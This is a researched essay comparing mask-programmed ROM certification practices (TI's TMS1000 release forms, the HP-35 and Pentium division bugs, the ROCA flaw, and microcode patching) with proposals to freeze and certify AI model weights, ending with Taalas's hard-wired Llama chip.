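# Mask-programmed ROM as a precedent for freezing and certifying AI models

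## How was a program fixed in a TMS1000, and who vouched for it?

Mask-programmed ROM is read-only memory whose contents a factory sets while making the chip. Chip makers build a chip in layers and print each layer through a patterned plate called a mask. The pattern on one of the masks encodes the data, which nobody can rewrite afterwards. From the 1970s onwards, manufacturers used this memory to put finished programs into products such as cash registers and household appliances.

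A developer could similarly freeze an AI model on a certain date, certify it once, and ask everyone to trust it from then on. Whether the chip trade offers a precedent depends first on what its process guaranteed and who vouched for the result. The TMS1000 is a good starting case because it was early and very simple, and because its maker, Texas Instruments (TI), wrote down how a customer's program got into the silicon.

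### The chip and its one variable layer

The TMS1000, which Texas Instruments released in 1974, was a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip that is built into a product and runs one program. Its ROM held 1,024 eight-bit instructions, or 8,192 bits, according to the February 1976 edition of the company's *TMS 1000 Series Data Manual*. It also had 64 four-bit words of RAM, working memory that the program could write to and that was erased when the power went off. Four input lines carried signals in, usually from keys. Eleven individually controlled output lines, plus a group of eight more, drove displays and other parts. The chip had 43 basic instructions, and each took 15 microseconds at the fastest recommended clock speed.

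When powered on, the chip started executing at a fixed address in the ROM. The stored instructions, the contents of the RAM and the signals on the four input lines determined what it did next.

This type of ROM is a grid with room for a transistor wherever a row line crosses a column line. The mask for the gate layer determines whether a working transistor forms at each crossing. A working transistor reads as one binary value and a missing one as the other, so the program was a pattern of present and absent transistors. To change a single instruction, TI had to make a new mask and new chips, which engineers call a re-spin.

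TI described this as a "single-level mask technique", meaning that one layer carried everything that differed from customer to customer. That layer fixed both the program and what its instructions did. An instruction decoder inside the chip translated each eight-bit code into some combination of 16 elementary operations, and a customer could ask for a different translation. In TI's example, the code for "add eight to the accumulator" (the chip's main working register) becomes "add eight to the Y register" (the one it used for addressing memory). The customer also defined another decoder, which turned five bits into the eight grouped output signals, for instance to light the segments of a digit.

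### From source code to volume production in 1976

A customer first wrote the program in assembly language, which has a short mnemonic for each machine instruction. TI's assembler, which customers could use over nationwide time-sharing networks or at TI's own computer centres, translated the program into machine code. It also produced an "object deck", the same code in a form that could go to simulation equipment or the factory.

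The program then had to be checked, and TI provided two ways to do it. In software simulation, a larger computer imitated the chip and could print a trace of the instructions as they ran. Hardware simulation ran the code in real time on test equipment. This was presumably slower to set up, but it let the programmer test inputs that arrived at awkward moments, as key presses do.

TI also offered the SE-1, a version of the chip that fetched its instructions from external memory. A designer could build it into a prototype and change the program as often as necessary. By December 1976 TI was illustrating prototype systems with an erasable memory of 1,024 eight-bit words, the same size as the ROM it replaced.

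The customer checked and approved the algorithms before TI made the mask, while mistakes were still cheap to fix. It then sent TI the final object code and a list of the chip options it wanted. TI made the gate mask and processed the "slices" (wafers, the silicon discs on which many chips form at once). It then packaged the chips, tested them and shipped prototypes to the customer. If the customer approved the prototypes, TI released the part for volume production "as one unique version of the TMS 1000 family".

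The customer approved the program twice, first as code and then as chips. TI tested the packaged chips in between, but under the manual's procedure, the customer judged whether they worked as intended.

TI sometimes did more than manufacture the chip. On request, its application programmers would train a customer's designers and simulate their programs, and TI would write the whole program under contract. In that case, the customer and TI cooperated in the final checkout before the release of the object deck, according to a note to the flow chart in the December edition of Texas Instruments' *TMS 1000 Series Data Manual* (1976). The customer therefore took part in releasing even a program it had not written. The same note mentions a release form, which normally went to TI over the time-sharing network along with the deck.

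In February 1976, TI marked the manual's data as tentative and reserved the right to change the chip's specifications without notice. TI could therefore still revise its description of the hardware after the mask had been made and the customer's program was permanent.

### Who signed for what

Two later TI guides, for different chips, show what a customer had to sign on such a release form. One, from January 1997, covers a digital signal processor (a chip specialised in sound and similar signals), and the other, from January 2000, covers a family of mixed-signal processors. They are good evidence of how TI handled mask ROM orders in those years and weaker evidence for 1976. But the sequence of steps is so close to the 1976 one that it seems fair to read them as a more explicit version of the same arrangement.

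Texas Instruments' *TMS320C2xx User's Guide* (1997) describes a process in which the customer submitted the code with a release form, an acceptance form and a purchase order for prototypes. TI entered the code into its own system and sent it back to the customer for checking. The 1976 flow chart does not show the code being returned to the customer. TI produced prototypes only after the customer had approved the returned code, and started production only after the customer had approved the prototypes. If the customer rejected either, the job went back to the customer's design stage.

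By 2000 a single form with numbered sections accompanied the job through the factory. *Device Production Sequence*, a customer information page from Texas Instruments (TI), lists the steps for the chip described in the company's *MSP50C614 Mixed-Signal Processor User's Guide* (2000). The customer filled in Section 1 and sent the code. TI completed its own part and returned the form with "verification code", the program as TI was about to build it. The customer checked this code and signed Section 3. TI then made 25 prototypes, and the customer tested them and completed Section 4.

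Texas Instruments' *New Product Release Forms (NPRF)*, an undated form for the same family of chips, shows the wording that customers signed. In Section 3, a named person at the customer's company signed, with their title and the date, to certify that "the TI generated verification data has been checked and found to be ...". The same signature authorised TI to make the masks, the prototypes and any "risk units", which are chips a customer orders before approving the prototypes. In Section 4, the customer certified that the prototypes "have been received and tested and found to be acceptable", and authorised normal production.

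The customer gave both certificates to TI. On this form TI certified nothing about the program, not even that it had copied the program correctly into its own system, which the customer also had to check. TI's narrower obligation was to build chips that contained the data the customer had signed for and met TI's electrical specifications.

TI's legal notices also disclaimed responsibility for software. In Texas Instruments' *TMS7000 Data Manual* (1989), for a family of eight-bit microcontrollers, TI warranted its chips to its own current specifications but disclaimed liability for "customer product design" and "software performance". The 1997 notice repeats both disclaimers and adds that TI did not design or authorise its products for life-support equipment or other uses where a failure could kill. Customers needed written approval from a TI officer for such uses and carried the risk. Similarly,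 NEC Electronics' *Mask ROM Code Transfer Procedure*, an instruction sheet from the Japanese company's European arm, says that NEC took no responsibility for the data bits in the programmable area and that the customer had to define every bit.

The documents suggest that TI was responsible for making production chips match the data the customer had signed for. If a cash register with a matching chip still added up wrongly, the customer was responsible.

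The chips that the customer certified were not quite the same as the chips that went on sale. In 1997 and 2000, TI shipped its prototypes with nearly the same disclaimer, which said that it had assembled them on a prototype line rather than a qualified production line and could not state their reliability. In 2000 it also advised customers not to put them into production systems and predicted that they would fail more often than normal parts. The approval carried over to the production chips because both came from the same mask, which is a sound reason to trust that the program was the same but not to infer how long a chip would last.

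### Why a checksum could not settle the matter

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a longer piece of data, in the simplest case by adding up all the bytes. If two copies of a program have different checksums, the copies differ. A customer in 1997 might reasonably have planned to compare the checksum of a finished chip's ROM with that of the file it had sent to Dallas, and to stop worrying if they matched.

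Texas Instruments told customers that "a checksum comparison is not a valid means of verification", because it changed their code when converting it to the format its mask-making system needed. TI removed the address-relocation information, which specified where each piece of the program should go in memory, and laid the code down without gaps from the first ROM address to the last. It also wrote its own data into reserved locations of the ROM for testing the device. Customers therefore had to test the whole system to make sure that the reformatting had not affected how the program ran.

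The contents of the chip differed by design from the customer's file. Someone other than the author had altered the program after the author finished it, for legitimate reasons, and the evidence that the change was harmless came from running the altered program. This small technical point matters for any argument that treats mask ROM as the pure case of a frozen artefact.

The practice of reserving ROM locations goes back at least to 1989, when the TMS7000 manual had a section on it, but when it began is hard to establish. TI described all 1,024 words of the TMS1000's ROM as instructions, so that chip may not have had any reserved locations.

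By 2000 TI had partly closed the gap. The verification code it sent back to the customer already included the built-in self-test, a routine the chip uses to check itself, so the customer could inspect the combined contents before any mask existed. TI also stored a label in the chip. Texas Instruments' *Customer Information Fields in the ROM* describes addresses that held the device number, the mask number, the customer's version and revision numbers and the date of the mask. Its example is version 1.5 of a program, with a mask dated 16 August 1999. Unless the ROM's security setting blocked those addresses, a programmer could read them to find out which release a chip contained. The fields were in a test area of 2,048 words, a sixteenth of the ROM's address space, which was closed to the customer's program. A correct label identifies the release but does not show that the rest of the memory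 is correct, which has to be checked some other way.

The reference copy did not last for ever either. In 1997 TI deleted a customer's ROM code from its system one year after the final delivery. After that, anyone checking what the customer had approved would presumably have needed the customer's own records or had to read the code out of a chip.

### The other half of the comparison

The AI models in question are neural networks, such as the ones behind chatbots. A neural network consists of a structure, which lays out a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and the weights, which are the numbers that those operations use. In symbols, the network computes

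y = f(x; W)

where x is the input (a question, say), f is the structure, W is the full set of weights and y is the output. Two models with the same structure and different weights can behave in completely different ways. In that respect the weights play the part of the program in the ROM, and the structure, with the software and hardware that carry it out, plays the part of the rest of the chip.

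A fairly small language model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, nearly 14 million times the capacity of a TMS1000's ROM.

The origin is different as well. Nobody writes weights. They come from training, which starts from more or less random numbers and improves them by degrees. A computer runs the network on an example from a large body of data and measures the error, usually called the loss L, between the network's output and the desired one. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

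W(new) = W(old) − η ∇L

Here ∇L is the list of those calculated effects, one for each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For a large model, the computer repeats this step an enormous number of times. A TMS1000 programmer could explain what any of the 1,024 instructions was for, but a developer generally can't do that for a weight. Researchers have made some progress in working out what groups of weights do.

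Running a finished model is called inference. It reads the weights without changing them, much as the TMS1000 read its ROM. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change after a stated date. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training that adjusts an existing model's weights, for example to make it better at medical questions or more inclined to refuse dangerous requests. Findings about the old weights do not automatically hold for the new ones.

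Who can fine-tune or replace a model depends on how its developer releases it. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers. Users send it questions and receive answers, and the provider can change or withdraw it at any time. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. After that, the developer cannot correct the copies that other people hold.

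Engineers sometimes want a product to have field immutability, meaning that nobody can alter it once it is in users' hands. The TMS1000's program had this property completely, as neither TI nor the cash register's maker nor the shopkeeper could change it. Hosted and open-weight models lack it. The provider of a hosted model can still alter it, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can alter that copy, although the developer can't alter copies held by others. The closest AI equivalent to the TMS1000 is a hard-wired model, whose weights are part of a chip's circuits.

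AI developers have a far better tool than the 1997 checksum for telling whether two files are the same. A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short, fixed-length value called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of a single weight produces a completely different hash. A simple sum of bytes catches accidents but is easy to fool, since two errors can cancel out. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to make it infeasible for anyone to construct a different file with the same hash.

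### Integrity, verification and certification

The proposal to freeze a model, certify it once and trust it afterwards conflates three things that the chip process lets us distinguish.

An integrity check tests whether an artefact is the one that somebody approved, usually by comparing hashes. Passing does not show whether the artefact is any good. Verification establishes that an artefact behaves as its specification requires. Certification is a formal statement by a responsible party that an artefact has met stated requirements.

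TI used "verify" for two different checks. In the 2000 sequence, the customer "verifies" the returned code, which is mostly an integrity check, and later "verifies" that the prototypes work properly, which is verification in the sense used here. The warning about checksums uses the same word. AI policy documents also use it both ways, so it helps to check each time which meaning the writer intends.

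A perfect copy of a faulty program passes any integrity check but fails verification. The 1997 signal processor could fail an integrity check and still pass verification, because its ROM no longer matched the customer's file but the program in it could run exactly as the customer intended. A certificate is only as strong as the work behind it. Section 4 of TI's form required the customer to state that it had tested the prototypes and found them acceptable, but the form set no standard for the tests, so a customer could sign it after three months of testing or after an afternoon.

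For an AI model, integrity looks like the easy part to check, at least for anyone who has the file and can compute its hash. Verification needs a specification. A TI customer had one, or could write one, because it knew what each key on its cash register should do. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a model that accepts any sentence a user types.

In TI's process, the customer, who had usually also written the program, signed the form so that the factory would start production. No independent examiner took part. The shopkeeper who bought the finished cash register was not a party to the form and received no certificate. As a precedent, the sign-off on a mask ROM resembles a developer's own decision to release a model. It offers much less support for a certificate on which the public or a regulator could rely.

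## What happened when a frozen, approved program turned out to be wrong?

A manufacturer that found a mistake in its TMS1000 program after the sign-off had to have new chips made from a corrected mask, and the chips it had already sold kept the mistake. How much this mattered varied widely. A calculator, a processor, some older slot machines and a smartcard library all went on sale with a fault in something their makers had approved, and the makers had different options for dealing with it.

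### The HP-35 calculator, 1972

Hewlett-Packard (HP) launched the HP-35 in January 1972 for $395. It was the first pocket calculator with logarithms and trigonometric functions. Its program filled three ROM chips of 256 ten-bit instructions each, which together held slightly less than the ROM of one TMS1000.

*The HP-35 Design* (Cochran, 2011), a memoir by the engineer who wrote the program, describes how HP checked the design. The team simulated the chips on a larger computer, first gate by gate and then all together. This was too slow for testing the mathematics, so they ran all the algorithms through a faster simulation that modelled only the inputs and outputs of each part. They also generated test patterns that exercised virtually every circuit element in the finished chips.

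In the Computer History Museum's *David Cochran Oral History* (2010), Cochran recalls that he also did his own spot checks, picking numbers such as 46.32162, calculating the sine and comparing the result with printed tables to the eleventh and twelfth place. Then Fred Terman, a former dean of engineering at Stanford, tried a prototype. He entered 90 degrees and pressed a trigonometric key, and the display blinked because the program had divided by zero. Cochran had been so interested in obscure random numbers that he had never tried 90. He reprogrammed part of the ROM, and HP had new chips made before the launch.

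Other errors got through. Hewlett-Packard's *HP35 Errata Sheet*, sent to owners, lists inputs for which e^x was off by up to one percent. The best known is the natural logarithm of 2.02. Raising e to that power should give 2.02, but the calculator gave 2. For the arc sine of 0.0002, it gave half the right answer. For some very large negative values of x, e^x came out as the largest number the calculator could show instead of zero.

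The cause of the 2.02 error was obscure enough that a full explanation appeared only in 2006, when a collector published the contents of the early ROM and Laporte (2006), in *The Bugs in HP 35 early ROM*, traced the calculation step by step. The calculator worked out e^x in two passes. It first broke x into a sum of stored constants (ln 2, ln 1.1, ln 1.01, ln 1.001 and so on) by subtracting each one as many times as it would go. It then rebuilt the answer by multiplying 2, 1.1, 1.01 and the rest together the same number of times. In this case

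ln 2.02 = ln 2 + ln 1.01

so each of those two constants should have gone exactly once. But the calculator had rounded ln 2.02 to ten digits, and the stored constants were more precise than that. After subtracting ln 2, it had 0.009950330847 left, a hair less than its stored value for ln 1.01, which was 0.0099503308509. The subtraction therefore failed, and the program made up the difference with ln 1.001 nine times, ln 1.0001 nine times and ln 1.00001 five times.

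That is still a valid way to write the number. But in the second pass, the runs of nines and some meaningless trailing digits together pushed one digit of a register past 9. The register had no room for the carry, so 2.02 became 2.

Cochran's correction added two instructions that set the last seven digits of the leftover to zero. Laporte confirmed this by blanking out those two instructions in a simulation of the corrected program, which brought the wrong answer back. HP used the same correction in at least three later calculators.

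Missing this was understandable. Users could enter more than three trillion different numbers, so testing e^x for all of them on the calculator itself, at one a second, would have taken over 100,000 years. The failing inputs were also sums of the program's own constants, which random sampling was unlikely to hit.

Tom Olsen, an early buyer of the HP-35, found an error in the calculator, though it is unclear whether he was the first to do so. The Computer History Museum's *Documents related to HP-35 Calculator* (1972) include his correspondence with HP. HP wrote to owners and offered to exchange the ROM chips. In a letter reproduced in *The "eln(2.02) = 2" bug fully elucidated* (Laporte, 2006), HP's customer service manager promised replacements "sometime after the first of the year". Corrected calculators began to ship in January 1973, and the exchange started in February.

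The number of affected units is disputed. Laporte says that HP had sold about 25,000 calculators when the problem was discovered and that owners sent back only 5,000. In *The first sign of HP-35's ln(2.02) bug*, a discussion that Agajanian began in 2022, the collector Didier Lachieze says he has never seen internal HP evidence for the 25,000. He counts at least 77,194 calculators made before the correction, based on serial numbers. Both figures could be right if HP kept making the faulty version for some months after it learned of the error.

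Lachieze also looked at surviving calculators from those batches. Of the 173 whose status he knew, 53 had the corrected program. At that rate, roughly 24,000 calculators would have been repaired. This is weak evidence because surviving collectors' items are a poor random sample, but it suggests that the figure of 5,000 may be too low.

HP's total cost is not known either. According to *The HP-35* (2015), an illustrated history, the set of five main chips cost more than $100. At that price, the parts needed to replace three of the five chips would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars for 5,000 calculators, and well over a million for 24,000.

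The repair was possible because a technician could open the case and replace the ROMs, even though the chips themselves couldn't be changed. One contributor to the 2022 discussion, who was working for TI at the time, remembered having this done free at an HP centre in Dallas. Owners who didn't get the repair could follow the errata sheet's workaround and leave off the last digit of the affected number.

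### The Pentium's division table, 1994

Intel's Pentium processor, launched in 1993, divided numbers by a method that resembles long division but produces two binary digits of the answer per step. At each step the chip held a partial remainder p and the divisor d. It looked up a quotient digit q in a table and calculated the next remainder:

p(next) = 4 (p − q d)

The digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Because the method allows negative digits, the next step can correct a digit that is slightly too high, but only while the ratio p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. If p/d is 2.6, for example, choosing q = 2 makes the next ratio 2.4, which is within that range, but choosing q = 0 makes it 10.4, and the calculation can't recover.

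Intel stored the table's 2,048 cells in a programmable logic array, a more compact relative of ROM that also encodes its contents as a pattern of present and absent transistors. The designers put 0 in the cells they thought no calculation could reach. But calculations could reach five of those cells, which should have held 2.

Thirty years later, Ken Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the transistor pattern off the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the whole table. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. He attributes the error to a mathematical mistake. To save time, the chip used a fast form of addition that could make the remainder used for the lookup one cell (1/8) too low. The designers had to allow for this when they drew the boundaries between regions of the table, but they moved the upper boundary of the "2" region down by 1/8 when it should have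 stayed where it was.

Intel said that a script had left out a few entries while transferring the table into the design. The difference between this account and Shirriff's matters for certification. If Intel was right, the engineers approved a correct table and the chip failed to match it, so comparing the two would have caught the error. If Shirriff is right, the table itself was wrong and the chip matched it, so the chip would have passed any integrity check. Shirriff's account seems more convincing because the missing entries follow a misplaced boundary line, which a copying error would be unlikely to produce.

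In a third account, Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table late in the project, relying on a faulty proof that the testers also trusted. Shirriff doubts this, partly because Colwell says the table came from the earlier 486 processor, which did not use one for division. He suspects that Colwell, who worked at a different site, lacked first-hand information.

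Five of the table's 2,048 cells were bad, but a calculation reached one of them only after an unlikely run of carries, about once in nine billion random divisions. A test of a billion random divisions would have had about a 10% chance of hitting the flaw. Tests designed from the table would probably have missed it too, since an engineer who believes a cell is unreachable has no reason to test it.

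Intel's staff found the flaw in mid-1994 and quietly corrected the circuit for future production. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor working on prime numbers, noticed that three Pentium computers gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed a dozen magazines and people. The trade press reported the story on 7 November and CNN on 22 November. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could persuade its engineers that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers.

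Intel gave in the following week. In a press release of 20 December, Intel (1994) offered a free replacement chip to any owner who asked, at any time in the life of the computer, and apologised for a policy that had seemed "arrogant and uncaring" to some people. It still maintained that most owners didn't need one.

Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million to replace and write off flawed processors, more than two-fifths of the company's research and development spending that year. A public count of the flawed chips is harder to find, but Intel had told investors that it expected to ship several million Pentiums in 1994, which gives at least the order of magnitude.

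Intel and IBM disagreed about how serious the $475 million flaw was. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, thought it could happen every few days. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel. He thinks IBM's analysis used numbers contrived to trigger the error, and says that only Nicely appears to have noticed the flaw in actual use. When a division went wrong, the error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, but it could be as early as the fourth significant digit.

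But anyone with a Pentium could type in the published example and see the wrong answer every time. Ken Shoemaker, one of the chip's engineers, has suggested that this is why the outcry was so large. Intel could not argue that customers would never see the bug when they were already seeing it. How much the permanent error hurt Intel therefore depended much more on how easily people could demonstrate it than on how often it did any harm.

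In the new version of the table, Intel filled every unused cell in that part, not just the five, with 2, so it no longer mattered whether the designers had been right about which cells were reachable. This also removed the jagged boundaries that had made the table complicated to encode, and the number of rows in use fell from 112 to 74.

### Slot machines and approved images

In the HP-35 and Pentium cases, the manufacturer approved its own work. In many jurisdictions, an outside laboratory tests a slot machine's program, including the part that generates random numbers, and the regulator approves one exact version. Inspectors can then open a machine on the casino floor, compute a hash of the program memory (or a simpler signature on older equipment) and compare it with the approved value.

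This is an integrity check in the strict sense. It matters because a casino or a dishonest technician could gain a lot by swapping the program. It also gives the regulator a reason to dislike changes, because any new version needs a new approval.

Criminals later exploited a weakness in the approved programs themselves. A slot machine usually generates its random numbers with a formula that computes each one from the machine's internal state. If the formula is weak, somebody who knows it and watches enough games can work out the state and predict what comes next. The Austrian manufacturer Novomatic warned casinos in 2011 that players might be able to recognise patterns in some of its games. In 2014 a casino in St. Louis noticed suspicious wins on old machines made by the Australian company Aristocrat. Brendan Koerner reported in *Wired* in 2017 that a group based in Russia had studied such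 machines and was sending players around the world to use its predictions.

There seems to be no public count of the vulnerable machines or the total losses. Casinos could watch for the players and retire the older models, which many had kept for years because they still made money. Checking the hashes did not help, because every exploited machine could pass. Researchers had improved their methods, and computing had become cheaper, while the approved formula stayed the same. A certificate for a frozen AI model would have the same problem if it were based on resistance to the attacks known when the model was tested.

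### A certified cryptographic library, 2017

The ROCA flaw is a harder case for anyone who trusts expert certification. It was in a software library that the German chip maker Infineon supplied with its security chips, which went into identity cards, login tokens and laptop security modules. Laboratories and government bodies had examined products containing the library under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a licensed laboratory evaluates a product against a written security target and a national authority issues the certificate. The level of assurance was high by commercial standards.

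The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work out what the two primes are. Finding large primes is slow work for a small chip, so Infineon's library took a shortcut. It produced only primes of the form

p = k M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of a fixed set of small primes, and k and a vary from key to key. The resulting numbers were prime, and the keys encrypted and signed correctly. But there were far fewer possibilities than there should have been, and anyone who knew the pattern could use it to narrow the search.

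Matus Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in Brno, discovered the pattern by studying large numbers of keys the chips had produced, without needing access to the library's code. They told Infineon in February 2017 and made the flaw public that October. Affected chips dated back to at least 2012, so the flaw had gone unnoticed in certified products for about five years. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common size, would take at most tens of thousands of dollars of rented computing, which is expensive for an ordinary thief but cheap for a government.

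A functional test would not have revealed this, because nothing malfunctioned. The examiners would have needed to ask whether the shortcut left enough randomness, and to have the mathematical skill to answer. The design's confidentiality presumably made the flaw harder to catch, because it kept most people with that skill from looking at it.

Estonia had about 750,000 affected identity cards, which people used to sign documents and log in to public services. The authorities heard about the flaw at the end of August 2017. They could not repair the RSA routine in the chips, but the chips also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw didn't affect. Estonia had already built a system for updating cards over the internet, so cardholders could keep their cards and install new software and certificates at home with a card reader. The government suspended the old certificates in early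 November. Several hundred thousand people updated their cards over the following months, most of them remotely.

The security company Yubico, by contrast, had deliberately made the firmware of its YubiKey 4, a small USB login token, impossible to update so that attackers could not tamper with it. It therefore offered customers replacement tokens.

Estonia's advantage came from decisions made years earlier to include a second method in the chip and to allow remote updates. But the state also had to protect the update system from anyone who might use it to put bad software on the cards. Yubico had avoided that risk by not allowing updates, so it had to replace the hardware.

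### Repairs around fixed code

A maker that can't change a program or circuit can sometimes change the instructions, software or labels that go with it. HP told owners which digit to leave off. Intel mentioned a software workaround for the division flaw. An operating system update solved another Pentium bug, found in 1997, in which a certain sequence of instructions froze the processor until someone restarted it. Intel had also dealt with a multiplication fault in some of its earlier 386 processors by narrowing its claim about what they could do. It sold the faulty chips unchanged with the label "16 BIT S/W ONLY", for customers whose software did not use the faulty operation.

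A more systematic answer is to build a small changeable layer over the fixed code. Many processors carry out complicated instructions by running microcode, a sequence of simpler internal steps stored in ROM. The Pentium's microcode was permanent, but in the Pentium Pro, released in 1995, Intel added working memory beside the ROM for up to 60 microinstructions. Each time the computer starts, its startup software can load a patch into that memory, and the processor runs the patch instead of the faulty microcode. According to Shirriff, Intel had designed this feature to debug and test its own chips, and realized after the division flaw that it could also fix bugs in customers' machines.

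Microcontroller makers have used a similar device, the ROM-patch register. The chip has a few of these registers, each holding one ROM address. When the processor is about to fetch an instruction from one of those addresses, the hardware supplies a different instruction, typically a jump to corrected code in writable memory. The ROM still contains the error, but the processor no longer runs it.

These layers are cheap because they are small, but their size also limits what they can fix. A chip may have only a handful of patch registers, so its maker can fix a handful of mistakes but not a program that is wrong throughout. A patch also helps only if it can intercept the faulty code. The Pentium's division table was in a separate circuit, so a microcode patch could not have changed it. The patch would have had to steer the division instruction around the bad cells, which would probably have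 slowed division.

Intel warned investors in its *Form 10-K* (1995) that it could not promise a flawless design "despite rigorous testing standards". Because testing can miss flaws, processors need to be patchable. By 2024 Intel had used microcode patches for problems as different as faulty voltage settings and Spectre, a security weakness in the way processors guess which instructions they will need next.

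### Why some code stays permanent

A device that accepts patches needs a way to reject bad ones. Usually the manufacturer adds a digital signature to each patch using a secret key, and the device checks it with the matching public key. But software does the checking, and an attacker who can replace that software can make the device accept any patch. Adding a second program to check the first doesn't solve this, because the second program would also need to be protected from replacement.

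Engineers stop the regress with a boot ROM, a small program in permanent memory that runs first when the device is switched on. It checks the signature on the next program before handing over control, and that program checks the one after it. The public key for the first check, or a hash of it, is also in permanent memory. Every later check depends on the first, so engineers call the boot ROM the root of trust.

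Permanence is useful here because the boot ROM's job is narrow. It has to start the hardware, read a file, check a signature and stop if the check fails. The code can be short enough for several people to review line by line, and the specification rarely needs to change after the sale. Even so, researchers have found serious flaws in the boot ROMs of popular phones and games consoles. The makers could correct later production runs and sometimes make the flaw harder to reach, but the units already sold kept the flaw permanently.

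So the mature technology freezes as little as possible, keeping a small program permanent to control who may change the larger ones. Freezing an entire AI model and leaving nothing changeable around it would be much closer to the HP-35 than to a modern phone.

### The products that never needed a correction

These cases are a biased sample, because people write about frozen programs that failed expensively or embarrassingly, and rarely about a washing machine controller that worked for 15 years until the machine was scrapped. Manufacturers sold many millions of products with mask-programmed ROM, and most seem to have worked well enough for as long as anyone wanted to use them.

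The HP-35 was partly a success. HP sold nearly 350,000 according to *The HP-35*, or more than 400,000 as Cochran recalls. Even if all 77,194 calculators in Lachieze's count had the faulty program, most HP-35s shipped with a corrected program that was just as permanent. *The HP-35* reports that its author's own calculator still switched on after 45 years. The serial number dates that calculator to the second week of 1973, when Laporte says the error-free series began. If Laporte's figures are right, four out of five people with a faulty calculator never sent it back.

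Shirriff notes that Intel's 1995 list for the Pentium contained 21 known errors, including the division flaw. Most of the others never became news, and Intel did not have to replace millions of chips because of them. Anyone who looked only at recalls would greatly overestimate how often a permanent error leads to disaster.

The known cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because errors that nobody notices are never counted. Someone whose microwave oven ignores a key once will press it again and forget about it. For five years, the program containing the ROCA flaw would have counted as a success. There are surely many more frozen programs with mistakes than known cases, but probably only a small share of them caused serious trouble.

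The good record of mask ROM comes largely from simple products, so it is weak evidence about a frozen program that must handle almost anything a user might enter. A typical appliance controller had a few keys, a few outputs and a short list of tasks, and a careful engineer could test most of the combinations a customer would ever use. The HP-35 and the Pentium accepted any number within a vast range, and their errors occurred at inputs that nobody had thought to test.

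## Can a model's weights be fixed as firmly as a ROM program?

A TMS1000 program was permanent because it was part of the chip's structure. An AI developer can likewise build a model's weights into a chip, which makes them physically impossible to change. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights in an ordinary file and sign it, so that anyone who checks the signature will notice a change.

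Until recently, language models looked far too large for the chip option. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated in *BitROM* that with existing ROM designs, a model with seven billion weights would need more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon, even in a fairly modern manufacturing process. In February 2026, a start-up announced a chip of about eight square centimetres holding eight billion weights.

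### A language model in mask ROM

The start-up was Taalas, which three engineers from the chip company Tenstorrent had founded in Toronto in 2023. Its chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in mid-2024. The weights are in mask ROM, the same kind of memory that held the TMS1000's program. The chip also has SRAM, a fast writable memory that holds the intermediate results of the current conversation and small adjustments to the model.

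According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, the chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print in one piece. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it with its 6-nanometre process. Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, told the site that one transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication, but he kept the method secret. His engineers laid out much of the circuitry by hand, and he called the project "a throwback to the 1970s".

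An ordinary AI chip has to fetch the weights from separate memory for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. HC1 avoids this wait. In Taalas's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic gives a speed of 17,000 tokens a second for each user, which the company measured itself. Heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* comes closest to an outside check, reporting almost 16,000 tokens a second from the public chatbot. Nvidia reports about 230 for its H200 chip on the same model, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 1,936 on hardware from Cerebras. The power consumption, about 200 watts per card, is also Bajic's figure, and heise online found no independent benchmarks.

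To put a different model on the chip, Taalas changes two of the metal layers that connect the transistors. The chip has more than 100 layers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), so nearly all of the design stays the same. TI used a similar method in 1976, changing one layer.

Taalas says that a new model takes two months, but accounts differ on what that period covers. The Next Platform says it runs from receiving the weights to having working cards. SiliconANGLE says it runs only to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Manufacturing at 6 nanometres usually takes months by itself, so The Next Platform's faster timeline presumably depends on the factory keeping partly finished wafers in stock.

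HC1 also differed from TI's procedure in who approved the contents. A TI customer supplied the program and signed for it twice, whereas Taalas itself chose the model, compressed it, ordered the chip and tested the result. Bajic explains that Llama kept the logistics simple because it was small and openly available, and he doesn't mention Meta approving the chip. If OpenAI or Anthropic ordered chips for their own models, as The Next Platform imagines, they would have the same role as TI's customers.

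AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with Instinct, AMD's line of general-purpose AI processors. It completed the purchase on 17 November, as 박 (2026) reported in the Korean online news article *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional.

HC1 still seems to be the only chip Taalas has shown publicly. As of February, the company planned to release a mid-sized reasoning model on the same platform in the spring and a frontier model on a denser platform, HC2, in the winter. HC2 should hold about 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with a trillion weights would need around 50 chips. Mask costs are another obstacle at that scale. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that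 the masks for hard-wiring the 120-billion-weight GPT-oss in the most direct way would cost $6 billion or more.

### Adapters leave part of the model writable

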